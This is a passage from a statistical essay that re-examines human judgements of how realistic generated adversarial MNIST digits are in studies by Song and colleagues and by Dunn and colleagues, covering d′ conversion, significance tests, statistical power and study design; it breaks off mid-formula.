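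Song and colleagues therefore raised ε until a 100-step PGD attack roughly matched their own attack's success rate. Against the Raghunathan network, PGD reached 86.0 per cent at an ε of 0.31, compared with 86.6 per cent for their attack. Against the Kolter–Wong network, they stopped at an ε of 0.2, where PGD reached 83.5 per cent, compared with 88.8 per cent for theirs. This looser match favours PGD, which would have needed a larger and more visible change to reach 88.8 per cent.

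Song and colleagues paired each adversarial digit with a random image from the dataset and asked judges to highlight the synthesised one. They do not mention matching the pairs by digit, so a generated 7 may have appeared beside a real 3. The table gives the results, with d′ calculated from the identification rates.

| Target network | Attack | Identification rate | Evasion rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
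| Raghunathan | Generated digits | 76.8% | 23.2% | 1.04 |
| Raghunathan | PGD, ε = 0.31 | 92.9% | 7.1% | 2.08 |
| Kolter–Wong | Generated digits | 78.2% | 21.8% | 1.10 |
| Kolter–Wong | PGD, ε = 0.2 | 87.6% | 12.4% | 1.63 |

Judges spotted the generated digits less often than the PGD digits, but still more than three-quarters of the time, so the generated digits were far from passing as real.

The paper doesn't report how many trials or judges this test used. Song and colleagues' conference poster describes only the labelling vote, and the description of their published code mentions the labelling web pages but no record of the answers. The lead over PGD is still probably real. If the trials were independent, about 40 per attack would make the 16.1-point gap on the Raghunathan network statistically significant, and about 125 would do so for the 9.4-point gap on the Kolter–Wong network. Both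 counts are small for a Mechanical Turk study. But without the actual count, nobody can calculate a margin of error for any rate in the table, including the 21.8.

Song and colleagues expected their lead to grow as generators and defences improved. Better generators should help, but their results give less support to the point about defences, since the Kolter–Wong network has a much stronger proof but shows a smaller gap. PGD needed less noise to fool that network, so judges missed the altered digits more often.

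### What else moves the rates

Another NeurIPS reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper found the comparison with PGD strange. The reviewer thought the PGD digits looked like ordinary MNIST digits with a fuzzy background, which is very easy to notice when every real digit sits on plain black. The reviewer thought the generated digits looked tampered with too, and suggested repeating the test on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, where a busier background might hide the noise.

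The later study of cAdv by Bhattad and colleagues suggests that the reviewer was right about the background. In that study, the relaxed versions of BIM, which works much like PGD, evaded detection in about a third of trials on photographs, compared with 12.4 and 7.1 per cent for PGD on digits with changes of similar size. The two studies differ in other ways, including the question asked, so the background may not explain the whole difference, but a good part of PGD's poor result probably comes from the use of MNIST.

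Song and colleagues avoided CIFAR because they wanted labels that workers would find easy and unambiguous. Plain digits suit the labelling task, but they make the realism test unusually hard to pass for any attack that leaves noise in the background.

The PGD results also suggest that some answers were careless. Noise of up to 0.31 on a black background should be almost impossible to miss, yet judges missed it in 7.1 per cent of trials. Song and colleagues describe no attention checks for this test, but the PGD trials can serve as a rough one. If every attentive judge caught the noise, about 14 per cent of the answers were random clicks, by the same calculation as for the obvious fakes in the colourisation study. If the same share of answers was random in the trials with generated digits, attentive judges missed those digits in about 19 per cent of trials against the Raghunathan network and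 17 per cent against the Kolter–Wong network.

The evasion rates could also be higher than 23.2 and 21.8 per cent. Song and colleagues do not say whether they left the digits that had failed the labelling vote out of the realism test. If they included those digits and the judges caught every one, the rates for the successful digits were 26.8 and 24.5 per cent.

### Which network the 21.8 per cent belongs to

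The figure of 21.8 per cent is for the Kolter–Wong network. Dunn and colleagues quote it for "Wong and Kolter's locally-robust network", which is the same network. Both papers describe a network with a proof covering 94.2 per cent of the MNIST test digits at an ε of 0.1.

A reader who checks the attribution against the original paper could easily conclude that it is wrong. Song and colleagues never print 21.8, only the identification rate of 78.2. The caption to their picture of PGD digits above generated ones names only the Raghunathan network, which those examples attack, and gives only the ε of 0.31 used there. The results paragraph identifies both networks only by reference number. The reference number for Raghunathan's paper comes directly after the words "perturbation-based examples", so it looks like a citation for the PGD attack. The 78.2 appears two sentences later, in a sentence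 that begins "Against" and cites Kolter and Wong's paper by number.

The evasion rate for the Raghunathan network is 23.2 per cent, 1.4 points higher than the 21.8 per cent for the Kolter–Wong network. The difference is small, but it matters for the comparison by Dunn and colleagues, whose own attack had a rate of 24 per cent against the Kolter–Wong network. Using the Raghunathan figure as the benchmark by mistake would have cut their lead from 2.2 points to 0.8.

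## One generated digit among ten: the Oxford study of Dunn, Melham and Kroening

Song and colleagues left their generator unchanged and searched its inputs for digits that the target network would misclassify. Dunn, Melham and Kroening, computer scientists at Oxford, retrained the generator to produce such digits directly. They published the first version of their paper in May 2019. The revised version, *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019), appeared that October with a fourth author.

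In their ten-image task, where chance is 90 per cent, the evasion rate against the Kolter–Wong network was 50 per cent. In a second experiment with two images, the evasion rate was 24 per cent. Both rates are well short of perfect, but the first implies that judges could see the difference considerably better than the second does.

### A generator with two aims

The attack starts from an ordinary GAN whose generator has learned to draw any specified digit. The GAN's second network, the discriminator, estimates how closely each drawing resembles a real digit and predicts which digit it shows. The generator therefore learns to make its drawings look genuine and show the right digit.

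Fine-tuning then adds the aim of fooling the target network. If the requested digit is y, and f_c is the score that the target network gives to class c, the added loss is

L_attack = f_y − max f_c, taking the maximum over all classes c other than y.

This is the score for the requested digit minus the highest score for any other digit. It is negative when the network misclassifies the image, so the generator reduces it by drawing digits that the network misclassifies. Any wrong label counts in this untargeted version, while a targeted version aims for a particular one.

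The two aims conflict because a good network classifies realistic digits correctly, so changes that cause a misclassification tend to make the digit less realistic. Dunn and colleagues measured this conflict by working out, at each training step, which adjustment to the generator would reduce each loss fastest. They then compared the two directions on a scale from 1 (identical) to −1 (opposite), on which two random directions would rarely score more than 0.001 from zero. When they trained a generator from scratch on both losses, the score drifted towards −1.

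Training the generator on realism first reduced the conflict a good deal. The researchers also stopped rewarding the generator for making a mistake worse than it needed to be. They multiplied the two losses together after passing each through a function s:

s(L_GAN) · s(L_attack), where s(l) = 2 + l if l is positive, and 1 + eˡ otherwise.

L_GAN is the ordinary loss for realism. L_attack is below zero once the target network misclassifies a digit. The function s levels off below zero, so raising the network's confidence in the wrong classification reduces the generator's loss only slightly.

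Even with these changes, training tended to produce digits that nearly all fooled the network but looked noticeably unrealistic. So the researchers used the combined loss in only about a tenth of the training steps, chosen at random, and the ordinary loss in the rest. Using the combined loss more often would produce more successful attacks but less realistic digits. The 50 per cent evasion rate therefore depends on this proportion, and a different one could have given a higher or lower rate.

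A generator could also score perfectly by memorising real digits and reproducing them. To rule this out, Dunn and colleagues picked ten generated digits that looked similar to the training data and searched for the real digit closest to each. Even the closest matches differed from the generated digits by much more than a typical pixel attack changes an image. Ten images are a small sample, but copying would probably have shown up among them.

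### Which digits the judges saw

The researchers fine-tuned a separate generator for each of the ten target labels, plus one for the untargeted attack. They kept only the digits that the target network misclassified in the intended way. For each combination of requested digit and wrong label, they stopped at 200 such digits or after 100 seconds. One combination produced none. In the results tables, it is a 1 that the Kolter–Wong network classifies as a 0, but in the text it is the reverse.

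The researchers tried the attack on five networks with proofs of robustness but, because of cost, ran the human experiments on only one, the Kolter–Wong network. For comparison, they repeated the experiments on an ordinary network with no such proof. They also tested digits made by the generator before it was fine-tuned, again keeping only those that happened to fool the network.

As in the study by Song and colleagues, workers on Mechanical Turk first named the digits. In the untargeted attack on the Kolter–Wong network, their answers matched the requested digit 80 per cent of the time. The match rate was lowest for 3s, at 53 per cent, and highest for 0s, at 95 per cent.

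### Finding the fake

For the realism experiment, workers first studied examples from the real dataset. They then saw ten images, nine real and one generated, and picked the one they thought was most likely to be computer-generated. The examples showed them what real digits looked like but not the generator's typical flaws. Workers who had practised on its output might have found more of the fakes.

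The researchers collected 100 answers for each combination of requested digit and target label, and another 100 for each digit in the untargeted attack, so an untargeted rate is based on about 1,000 answers. They describe each set of 100 as answers from 100 judges in one passage and as 100 judgements in another, and do not report how many different people took part. They discarded a worker's task if more than 1 per cent of its questions were blank, which makes most sense if each task contained many questions. Many of the 1,000 answers may therefore have come from the same people.

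The other safeguards dealt with different kinds of bad data:

- Only workers with good track records could take part, which keeps out people already known for poor work.
- The instructions told workers to give particular answers to certain questions. This catches people who skip the instructions, and the researchers rejected about 10 per cent of the work for failing it.
- Workers had to spend a minimum time on each question, so they could not earn money by clicking as fast as possible. Someone who waits out the minimum and then clicks at random would still get through.
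- A correct pick earned a bonus that nearly doubled the pay for that image, which gave workers a reason to look carefully.

None of these checks measures how many answers in the realism experiment were random. The labelling experiment included images with known labels, which almost nobody got wrong, but the realism experiment had no equivalent, such as the obvious fakes in the colourisation study. The omission matters more with ten images than with two, because a random click misses the forgery nine times in ten rather than half the time. If a tenth of the answers were random, attentive judges missed the generated digit in about 46 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for all answers together.

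The bonus also affects how to interpret the 50 per cent evasion rate. The judges knew that exactly one of the ten images was generated, and they earned more for finding it. People who had no reason to doubt a digit would presumably miss generated ones more often. A fair comparison with another attack would need the same incentive in both studies, and Song and colleagues mention no bonus in theirs.

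### What fine-tuning did to realism

The table shows the results for both networks, before and after fine-tuning. The targeted figures are averages over the ten target labels.

| Target network | Generator | Label matches request (untargeted) | Ten-image evasion (untargeted) | Ten-image evasion (targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolter–Wong | Fine-tuned | 80% | 50% | 44% |
| Kolter–Wong | Before fine-tuning | 66% | 53% | 49% |
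| Ordinary | Fine-tuned | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Ordinary | Before fine-tuning | 80% | 68% | 62% |

Judges missed the digits generated before fine-tuning in 53 per cent of trials and the fine-tuned ones in 50 per cent, so the earlier digits were, if anything, slightly more realistic. In the first version of the paper, however, Dunn, Melham and Kroening describe them as "slightly less realistic".

A gap of three points would be weak evidence alone, but most of the individual comparisons support it. There are 22 comparisons, one for each target label and one for the untargeted attack, on each of the two networks. The generator had the higher evasion rate before fine-tuning in 20 of them. The exceptions are the attacks on the Kolter–Wong network with target labels 6 and 8.

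In the revised version, Dunn and colleagues say instead that fine-tuning roughly maintains realism. That is a fairer description of the ten-image results, although it omits a small, consistent loss. Fine-tuning helped because the generator's digits then fooled the network far more often, and more of those that did still showed the requested digit. A patient attacker could generate digits without fine-tuning until the network made a mistake, and the results would look at least as genuine as those from the fine-tuned attack.

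The averages hide large differences between digits, as they did between types of object in the cAdv study. In the untargeted attack on the Kolter–Wong network, participants failed to identify generated 9s in 67 per cent of trials and generated 7s in 39 per cent.

### How selecting successful images affects the comparison

Judges missed the fine-tuned digits 60 per cent of the time when the target was the ordinary network and 50 per cent when it was the robust one. They saw only digits that had already fooled the target network, not a fair sample of either generator's output. Since different networks make mistakes on different digits, the gap does not establish that the robust network forces the attack to distort its digits more.

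The generator from before fine-tuning helps show how much this selection can matter, because nobody had yet trained it against either network. If the researchers used the same generator in both experiments, any real difference in realism had to come from which digits they kept. Judges missed 68 per cent of the digits that fooled the ordinary network and 53 per cent of those that fooled the Kolter–Wong network. This gap would arise if the Kolter–Wong network mostly misclassifies digits that also look odd to people, while the ordinary network misclassifies normal-looking ones as well.

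This 15-point difference is larger than the 10-point difference after fine-tuning, so selection alone could explain the lower score against the Kolter–Wong network. That score is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning against a robust network damages the images more.

The filter also complicates the rates because, as in the attack by Song and colleagues, it lets through images in which the generator drew the wrong digit and the network classified that digit correctly. Some of these images may look entirely genuine.

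In the untargeted attack on the Kolter–Wong network, workers' labels disagreed with the requested digit 20 per cent of the time. If those mislabelled digits all looked perfectly genuine, they would have escaped in 90 per cent of trials. The evasion rate for the remaining digits would then be

(50 − 0.20 × 90)/0.80 = 40 per cent.

If judges had instead caught every mislabelled digit, the rate for the others would be 50/0.80, or 62.5 per cent. The same calculation for the ordinary network gives a range of 57 to 67 per cent. The ranges overlap, so the correctly labelled digits may not have been harder to spot when the target was the ordinary network. Some of the disagreements probably came from workers misreading a correct digit, in which case the true ranges are narrower.

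A study could avoid both problems by having people label the digits first, then reporting realism only for those that are really adversarial. To compare the output of two generators, it would also need to show judges a random sample from each, including the digits that failed to fool the network.

### The same attack with two images

Dunn and colleagues repeated the realism experiment with one real digit and one generated digit to compare their attack with that of Song and colleagues. The evasion rate for the untargeted attack on the Kolter–Wong network was 24 per cent.

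The main text treats 24 per cent as the rate at which the generated digit passes for the real one, which fits the other results. The captions to the detailed results say instead that these numbers count the judgements that correctly identified the generated digit. That cannot be right, because judges would then have mistaken the real digit for the fake three times in four, even though they found the fake among ten images five times as often as they would have by guessing.

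Because the two tasks have different chance levels, comparing their results means converting both rates to sensitivity (d′). The table by Hacker and Ratcliff gives the exact values, and Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, offers a close approximation for a pocket calculator:

d′ ≈ K · ln[(M − 1)P/(1 − P)], with K = 0.86 − 0.085 · ln(M − 1).

Here M is the number of images and P is the identification rate. The expression in square brackets is how many times as likely a judge is to pick the forgery as any one real image. With ten images, judges picked the forgery in 50 per cent of trials and each real digit in about 5.6 per cent on average, so the ratio is 9. K is 0.673, and d′ is about 1.48. With two images, the ratio is 76/24, or about 3.2, K is 0.86, and d′ is about 0.99. Hacker and Ratcliff's values for d′ are 1.47 and 1.00.

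If the digits and the judges' eyesight were the same in both experiments, the two values of d′ should match. The d′ of 1.47 from the ten-image experiment predicts an evasion rate of 15 per cent with two images, but the measured rate was 24 per cent. The d′ of 1.00 from the two-image experiment predicts 66 per cent with ten images, but the measured rate was 50 per cent. Each measured rate comes from about 1,000 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

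### Why the two tasks may disagree

The standard model assumes that generated digits vary as much as real ones in how fake they look. They may well vary more, if the generator draws some digits almost perfectly and badly malforms others. In an extreme case, judges would always spot 52 per cent of the generated digits and be unable to tell the other 48 per cent from real ones. With two images, they would spot the generated digit in 52 per cent of trials and guess it correctly in another 24 per cent, for a total of 76 per cent, which matches the measured rate. With ten images, correct guesses would add only about 5 percentage points, for a total of 57 per cent and an evasion rate of 43 per cent.

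The measured 50 per cent lies between this 43 and the standard model's 66. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* gives the general calculation for line-ups in which the two kinds of item vary by different amounts. In its example, accuracy is 74 per cent with two items, 64 with three and 58 with four. Under the equal-variance model, an observer who scored 74 per cent with two items would score only about 61 with three and 52 with four. The Oxford results would agree with each other if judges always picked the digit that looked most fake and generated digits varied about 1.85 times as much as real ones.

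The table repeats the comparison for all four sets of digits, using the untargeted results. The last column shows the predictions for ten images based on the two-image rate. The lower figure is calculated by assuming that every generated digit is either obvious or flawless, and the higher one by assuming equal variation.

| Target network | Generator | Two-image evasion (d′) | Ten-image evasion (d′) | Predicted ten-image evasion |
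|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolter–Wong | Fine-tuned | 24% (1.00) | 50% (1.47) | 43–66% |
| Kolter–Wong | Before fine-tuning | 41% (0.32) | 53% (1.39) | 74–84% |
| Ordinary | Fine-tuned | 30% (0.74) | 60% (1.18) | 54–74% |
| Ordinary | Before fine-tuning | 29% (0.78) | 68% (0.93) | 52–73% |

Uneven quality can explain three of the four rows, but it does not easily explain the row for digits that fooled the Kolter–Wong network before fine-tuning. Those digits did very well in pairs and much worse among ten. For uneven quality to produce both results, many of them would have to look more genuine than the real digits beside them.

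Something may have gone differently in that experiment. Its two-image evasion rates are between 36 and 44 per cent for every target label, while the other three experiments each average between 22 and 30 per cent. Random clicking would have to account for nearly two-thirds of the answers to raise a rate of 25 per cent to 41. The paper does not explain the result, and its main text does not discuss it.

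That result matters for the claim that fine-tuning roughly maintains realism. Fine-tuning against the Kolter–Wong network lowered the evasion rate by 3 points with ten images and by 17 with two. On the ordinary network, the two-image rates barely differ. Either fine-tuning against the robust network reduced realism much more than the ten-image task showed, or the 41 per cent is unreliable. The second seems more likely, because 41 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the ten-image rate for the same kind of digits.

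The tasks may also draw on different skills. Among ten images, a judge can look for the odd one out without knowing in advance whether generated digits tend to be too smooth or too ragged. With two images, neither is the odd one out, so a judge who sees a difference must still know which one looks generated. *A table of d′ for M-alternative odd-man-out forced-choice procedures* (Craven, 1992) gives separate d′ values for tasks in which people need not consider the direction of the difference, and it starts at three items. The Oxford judges had already studied real digits, but seeing nine more on the screen would still have helped them.

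Untrained people may also find pairs harder for other reasons. In *Spatial four-alternative forced-choice method is the preferred psychophysical method for naive observers*, Jäkel and Wichmann (2006) recommend giving such people four choices on the screen. Most Mechanical Turk workers are presumably untrained in such tasks.

The bonus probably rewarded effort less in the two-image task, too. Suppose it doubled the pay for a correct answer and applied to both tasks. A worker clicking at random on pairs would earn it half the time, and a judge who was right in 76 per cent of trials would earn only about 17 per cent more. With ten images, a judge who was right half the time would earn about 36 per cent more than a random clicker. If workers therefore took less care over pairs, the two-image evasion rate would be too high. Carelessness is more likely to explain part of the difference for the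 fine-tuned digits than all of it, because explaining all of it would require about a quarter of the two-image answers to be random and none of the ten-image ones.

In the targeted attacks on the Kolter–Wong network, generated 1s that the network classified as 6s had the highest evasion rate in both tasks, at 81 per cent with ten images and 38 per cent with two. The tasks evidently measure something in common, but the standard conversion between them is too rough for close comparisons. For the fine-tuned attack on the same network, the converted rate differed from the measured two-image rate by 9 points, about four times the 2.2-point gap between this attack and that of Song and colleagues.

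## Is 24 per cent different from 21.8 per cent?

In the first version of their paper, Dunn and colleagues compare their two-image evasion rate of 24 per cent with the 21.8 per cent of Song and colleagues and call the difference "probably not statistically significant". They could not check this properly because the earlier paper does not give the number of trials in its realism test. The revised version includes both figures but omits the remark.

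The remark is right however many trials the earlier test had. But the data also fit a real lead of four or five points, so they don't show that the two attacks are equally realistic.

### The test, step by step

The usual way to compare two percentages is the two-proportion z-test. It divides the difference between them by the standard error of that difference, calculated as if the true rates were equal.

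Suppose that each study had 1,000 trials. For Dunn and colleagues this is close to the real number, since they collected about 100 answers for each of the ten digits. For Song and colleagues it is a guess. The generated digit then escaped 240 times in one study and 218 times in the other. If the true rates are equal, the best estimate of the common rate is 458 escapes in 2,000 trials, or 22.9 per cent. The standard error of the gap is

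√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = √(0.229 × 0.771 × 0.002) = 0.0188,

or 1.88 points. That is more than the 1.3 points for either rate alone, because luck can move both of them. The gap of 2.2 points is 2.2/1.88 = 1.17 standard errors, so z is 1.17 and the p-value is 0.24. If judges really missed both kinds of digit equally often, about one pair of studies in four would still show a gap at least this large.

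The 95 per cent interval for the gap is 2.2 ± 1.96 × 1.88 points, or −1.5 to +5.9. The results are therefore compatible with Song and colleagues' digits being slightly more realistic, or with the Oxford digits having a lead large enough to be worth reporting.

Two details could shift these numbers, but neither would make the difference statistically significant. The 24 per cent is rounded, so the unrounded average could be anywhere from 23.5 to 24.5, which gives p-values from 0.36 to 0.15. The calculation also treats the answers as independent. Applying the design effect of 2.4 calculated earlier for stAdv would widen the interval to between −3.5 and +7.9 points.

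### The missing trial count

The number of trials behind the 21.8 per cent matters less than one might expect. The table shows the result of the comparison for several possible values of that number, with 1,000 trials behind the 24 per cent in each case.

| Trials behind the 21.8% | 95% interval for the gap, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.3 to +10.7 | 0.61 |
| 500 | −2.3 to +6.7 | 0.34 |
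| 1,000 | −1.5 to +5.9 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | −0.6 to +5.0 | 0.12 |
| Unlimited | −0.4 to +4.8 | 0.10 |

In the last row the 21.8 per cent is exact, so all the uncertainty comes from the 24 per cent, and the p-value is still near 0.10. To get it below 0.05 against an exact benchmark, Dunn and colleagues would have needed about 1,450 trials of their own.

### How many trials it would take

A study large enough to find a gap of 2.2 points would have to be several times bigger. The number of trials needed for each attack is about

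n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance. The 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, because 80 per cent of a bell curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its centre. With true rates of 24 and 21.8 per cent, n is about 5,700 per attack. With 1,000 per attack, the power is about 22 per cent, so a real gap of this size would go undetected in nearly four out of five studies.

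The next table gives the numbers for other gaps, starting from an evasion rate of 21.8 per cent for the weaker attack.

| True gap | Trials per attack for 80% power | The same with a design effect of 2.5 | Power with 1,000 independent trials per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6,900 | 17,300 | 19% |
| 5 points | 1,150 | 2,900 | 74% |
| 10 points | 300 | 760 | over 99% |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, because the formula squares the gap. A study with 1,000 trials per attack is good at detecting gaps of ten percentage points and fair at detecting gaps of five, but nearly useless for gaps of two.

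Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With 1,000 trials each, two rates near 23 per cent must differ by at least 3.7 points to be significantly different. If the true gap is 2.2 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by two-thirds or more. *Problems with the concept of statistical significance* calls this the statistical significance filter. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, demonstrate it by simulating pairs of unrelated variables. The correlations that were significant by chance were larger in smaller samples, roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100.

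Very large studies are possible. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* reports 749,828 answers from 50,444 people, collected through a public website where visitors could test their own skill. Comparing two attacks at 5,700 trials each would take 11,400 answers, less than 2 per cent of that number. However, a difference of two missed forgeries per hundred may not be worth the effort.

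### Two other gaps in the same study

The same test applies to two other comparisons that Dunn and colleagues report. Both come from the ten-image task and the untargeted attack, with about 1,000 answers on each side.

Against the Kolter–Wong network, the evasion rate was 53 per cent before fine-tuning and 50 per cent after. This 3-point drop has a standard error of 2.24 points (z = 1.3, p = 0.18) and a 95 per cent confidence interval of −1.4 to +7.4 points.

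The fine-tuned attack scored 60 per cent against the ordinary network and 50 per cent against the Kolter–Wong network, a gap of 10 points. With a z of 4.5, a gap this large would arise by luck less than once in 100,000 pairs of studies. The interval for the gap runs from 5.7 to 14.3 points.

Even this second result assumes that the answers are independent. A design effect divides z by its square root, so it would have to be (4.5/1.96)², or about 5.3, to bring z from 4.5 down to 1.96. The colourisation study implied a correlation of 0.06 to 0.19 between answers from the same worker. At 0.19, a design effect of 5.3 requires about 24 answers per worker, and at 0.06 it requires about 72. The Oxford tasks were probably long, so workers could plausibly have given that many answers.

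However, if the same workers judged the digits for both networks, a sharp-eyed worker would have lowered both evasion rates, so the difference between them would have been affected less than either rate. Determining how reliable the ten-point gap is would require the individual answers, labelled by worker. Even if the gap is real, it may reflect which digits each network happened to misclassify, as the results from before fine-tuning suggest.

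### Eighty-nine small experiments

The averages above combine many smaller results, some of them striking. For the generator before fine-tuning, Dunn and colleagues print a grid of ten-image evasion rates against the Kolter–Wong network. Each cell covers one pair of labels, such as a 9 that the network classifies as a 4, and is based on 100 judgements. The grid has 89 such cells, plus a column of ten for the untargeted attack. The 89 rates average 48.7 per cent and range from 27 per cent, for 1s classified as 6s, to 74 per cent, for 9s classified as 4s.

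The rates would vary somewhat even if all the pairs were equally realistic. If the true rate were 48.7 per cent, a rate based on 100 independent judgements would have a standard error of 5 points. About 95 per cent of the 89 cells should then lie between 39 and 58 per cent, with four or five outside. The lowest and highest would typically be near 36 and 61 per cent.

This is the multiple comparisons problem. A researcher who tests each cell against the average at the usual 0.05 threshold has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. Over 89 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸⁹, or 99 per cent. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a demonstration in which Bennett and colleagues found significant "activity" in brain-imaging data from a dead salmon. The activity disappeared once they corrected for the number of tests.

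The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 89 tests, the threshold becomes 0.00056, and a cell meets it only if its rate is below 31 or above 66 per cent, about 17 points from the average. Four cells are clearly beyond those limits, at 27, 30, 73 and 74 per cent. The rates across the grid also vary more than chance alone would produce. Twenty cells lie outside the range from 39 to 58 per cent, when four or five would be expected, and the standard deviation is 8.7 points instead of the expected 5.

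Repeated answers from the same workers could produce this pattern even if the images did not differ. If a handful of workers supplied the 100 judgements in each cell, differences in their skill would raise the percentages in some cells and lower them in others. A design effect of 3 would account for the whole spread.

A better check is whether cells with the same requested digit resemble one another, and they do. The nine cells for 9s average 59 per cent, while those for 1s and 2s average 43 and 42. An analysis of variance compares these differences with the observed scatter among cells for the same digit, which already includes the effect of repeated answers within a cell. The differences between digits remain significant (p ≈ 0.003). The ten untargeted cells, which hold separate judgements, show the same pattern, with the 9s highest at 68 per cent and the 1s and 2s lowest at 42 and 43.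 Some digits are therefore harder to tell from real ones than others, unless workers were assigned by digit and those who judged the 9s happened to be unusually poor at the task.

The 74 per cent is still probably too high, because the most extreme cell in a grid is usually extreme partly by luck. Even if all 8,900 judgements were independent, about a third of the variance between cells would be noise, and the expected result from a fresh 100 judgements on the same pair would be about 66 per cent. That is the better planning estimate for an attacker choosing the most deceptive kind of digit.

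### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

The lack of a significant difference between 24 and 21.8 per cent does not show that the attacks are equally realistic. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this error extremely common. The interval for the difference is a better guide. It runs from −1.5 to +5.9 points, which excludes a large lead for either attack but not a moderate one. To claim that two attacks are equal, a researcher needs an equivalence test, with a margin fixed before the data are collected.

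For the untargeted attacks, the gap between 53 and 50 per cent is not significant with about 1,000 answers a side. But Dunn and colleagues ran the same comparison for the targeted attacks, with about 8,900 answers a side, and found 49 per cent before fine-tuning and 44 per cent after. That gap has a z of about 6, and would stay significant unless the design effect reached nine or ten. Someone who had concluded from the untargeted results alone that there was no difference would probably have been wrong.

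### One attack differs from chance and the other does not

Researchers often test each attack against chance instead of testing the attacks against each other. If attack A does not differ significantly from 50 per cent and attack B does, that does not show that A is more realistic than B.

Gelman and Stern (2006) explain that this doesn't follow because a large change in significance can go with a small, non-significant change in the underlying quantity. *Problems with the concept of statistical significance* gives a numerical example. One effect is 25 with a standard error of 10, which gives a p-value of about 0.012. Another is 10 with the same standard error, which gives 0.32. The first is significant and the second is far from significant. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so its p-value is about 0.29.

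Even p-values far apart can differ by chance, not just those on either side of the arbitrary 0.05 threshold. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) considers two runs of an identical experiment, with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would ignore the first and publish the second, but the two results are only 1.1 standard errors apart, a difference that chance could easily produce.

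It would be easy to make this mistake with AdvGAN and stAdv. AdvGAN's score does not differ significantly from 50 per cent and stAdv's does, mostly because the stAdv study collected over five times as many choices. A direct test of the 2.4-point gap between the two scores gives a z of 0.98 and a p-value of 0.33, so the gap is not statistically significant.

This mistake is widespread in other fields. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examines studies of whether a treatment affects males and females differently. The researchers tested that difference directly only 29 per cent of the time. In most other cases, they found a p-value below 0.05 for one sex but not the other, and treated that as a difference between the sexes.

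### Rates from separate studies

The z-test accounts for chance variation in the answers but not for differences between the studies, and those differences can be much larger.

Two recent studies asked people whether single portraits were real or AI-generated. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, participants were right 54 per cent of the time. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 participants averaged 85 per cent. The studies used different portraits and recruited different people, so the gap does not show that the second group was better at spotting AI-generated images. Equipment also matters, since participants in the second study who used computers were more accurate than those who used phones.

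The choice of images alone can produce a gap of this size. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) had six image generators produce copies of the same 200 photographs, of subjects such as damaged cars and spoiled food. They asked 136 people to judge a mixture of real and generated pictures one at a time. The participants recognised 48.5 per cent of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image as generated, and 93.0 per cent of those from Qwen-Image-Plus. With the same people and the same question, the detection rate would have been about 50 per cent if the study had used only the two generators that were hardest to detect, and about 88 per cent if it had used only the two easiest.

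These rates come from one experiment, so they are comparable. If the 1,308 definite answers about generated pictures were spread evenly, each generator received about 218. The 10-point gap between the two easiest generators then has a z of about 3.2, while the 2.5-point gap between the two hardest has a z of about 0.5.

The two studies of generated digits used the same target network and showed the same number of images on the screen, so they have more in common than most pairs of studies. But only Dunn and colleagues describe practice examples, a minimum time per question and a bonus for correct answers. If the bonus applied to the two-image task and made workers look more carefully, the 24 per cent would have been higher without it, and the real lead is larger than 2.2 points. If the two groups of workers differed in skill, the real lead could be larger or smaller.

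Suppose that such differences typically move a study's rate by 3 points in one direction or the other. The standard error of the gap between two studies then becomes

√(1.88² + 3² + 3²) = 4.6 points,

and the margin grows from ±3.7 to ±9.1 points. Adding trials hardly helps, because even with unlimited trials the margin would be ±8.3. The 3 points are an assumption, and nobody has measured the true value for these tests. But when researchers retested the colourisation program mentioned earlier, its score moved by 4.5 points, twice the gap between the two attacks, although luck could explain that too.

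Two figures with the same name can measure different things. Dunn and colleagues describe their success rate of 80 per cent as "roughly comparable" to the 88.8 per cent that Song and colleagues reported earlier. But Dunn's figure appears to count individual answers, while Song's counts majority votes, which cancel out individual errors. If each of five workers independently had an 80 per cent chance of reading a digit correctly, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time. The real boost would be smaller, because workers tend to misread the same malformed digits, but it could easily account for the whole 8.8-point gap. We therefore can't tell from these two figures which attack keeps its labels better.

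### Putting both attacks in one experiment

The remedy is to test both attacks together, showing each worker digits from both in random order, beside real digits chosen in the same way. Pay, instructions and time limits would then be identical, and a careless or gifted worker would affect both rates. Since chance alone would decide which attack each trial tests, any systematic difference in the answers would have to come from the digits.

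The analysis still has to deal with repeated answers, and Makin and Orban de Xivry suggest mixed-effects models as perhaps the best solution. When answers are either right or wrong, the suitable version is mixed-effects logistic regression. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) used it because each participant gave several answers.

Logistic regression works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An evasion rate of 24 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.24/0.76 = 0.316, and one of 21.8 per cent to odds of 0.279, so the odds ratio is 1.13. *Mirror symmetry and aging* points out that when percentages are analysed directly, an average accuracy of 90 per cent can have an interval from 65 to 115 per cent, although accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. Using odds avoids this problem.

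For a trial with evasion probability P, the model is

log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁·A + u + v.

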